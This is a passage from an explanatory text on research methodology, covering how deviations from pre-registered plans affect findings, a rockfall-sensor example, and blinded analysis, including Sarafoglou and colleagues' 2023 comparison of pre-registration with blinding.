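The calculation also assumes that the card's failure had nothing to do with rockfalls. If a boulder hit the sensor and stopped it, the lost windows would probably have been successes. But if the sensor fails in hard frost, when rock seldom moves, they would probably have been failures, and leaving them out would make the method look better than it is. The entry should therefore include the cause of the failure, if anyone knows it. Better still, the team could look for another record of those two days, such as the road crew's log, as long as someone who doesn't know the stakes reads it.

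A long list of deviations is not necessarily a bad sign, and an empty one may mean only that nobody kept a record. But even clearly labelled deviations can affect the main finding, as in Yin's study of language models, whose headline result was a late addition. When several changes affect the main endpoint, readers should treat the result as exploratory, even if there was a good reason for each change.

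### Making the decisions on scrambled data

Many deviations happen because researchers have to plan an analysis for data they have never seen. Blinded analysis avoids this problem. Someone outside the team alters the data to hide the result, for example by shuffling the outcomes among the participants. The analysts clean the altered data, use it to check their assumptions, and choose a method. They then receive the real data and run the analysis once.

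In the rockfall study, an outsider could have replaced each recorded outcome with a random one and left the gaps where they were. The team would have noticed the two missing windows and could have written a rule for them without knowing whether it would help. Shuffling the outcomes would not have hidden the result, because the endpoint was the number of successes, which would have stayed the same.

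Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023) compared pre-registration with blinding in an experiment, using a project in which 120 teams of researchers analysed the same data to answer the same questions about religion and well-being. They asked 61 teams to pre-register their analysis and gave the other 59 a blinded version of the data. The blinded teams were less likely to depart from their plans (with a Bayes factor of about 71 for the difference), and those that did changed fewer parts of them. Sarafoglou and colleagues had also expected blinding to save time, but both methods took about equally long.

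The experiment measured deviations rather than errors, so it doesn't prove that a blinded team's answer is nearer the truth. A blinded team will naturally deviate less because it has already dealt with the surprises by the time it commits itself. Still, the finding removes one of the main difficulties in Rubin's argument, because analysts who adapt their method to features of the data while the result is hidden can't steer the analysis towards the answer they want.

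Blinding requires readers to trust that nobody on the team saw the real data, which is hard to establish if the data are public or the team collected them. Shuffling can also hide problems the analysts needed to see, such as an impossible relation between two variables that would have revealed a coding error. And a team that sees the answer to its registered question can still write its paper about a different one, as Protzko and colleagues did. The question and the primary endpoint therefore need a dated record before anyone prepares the blinded data.
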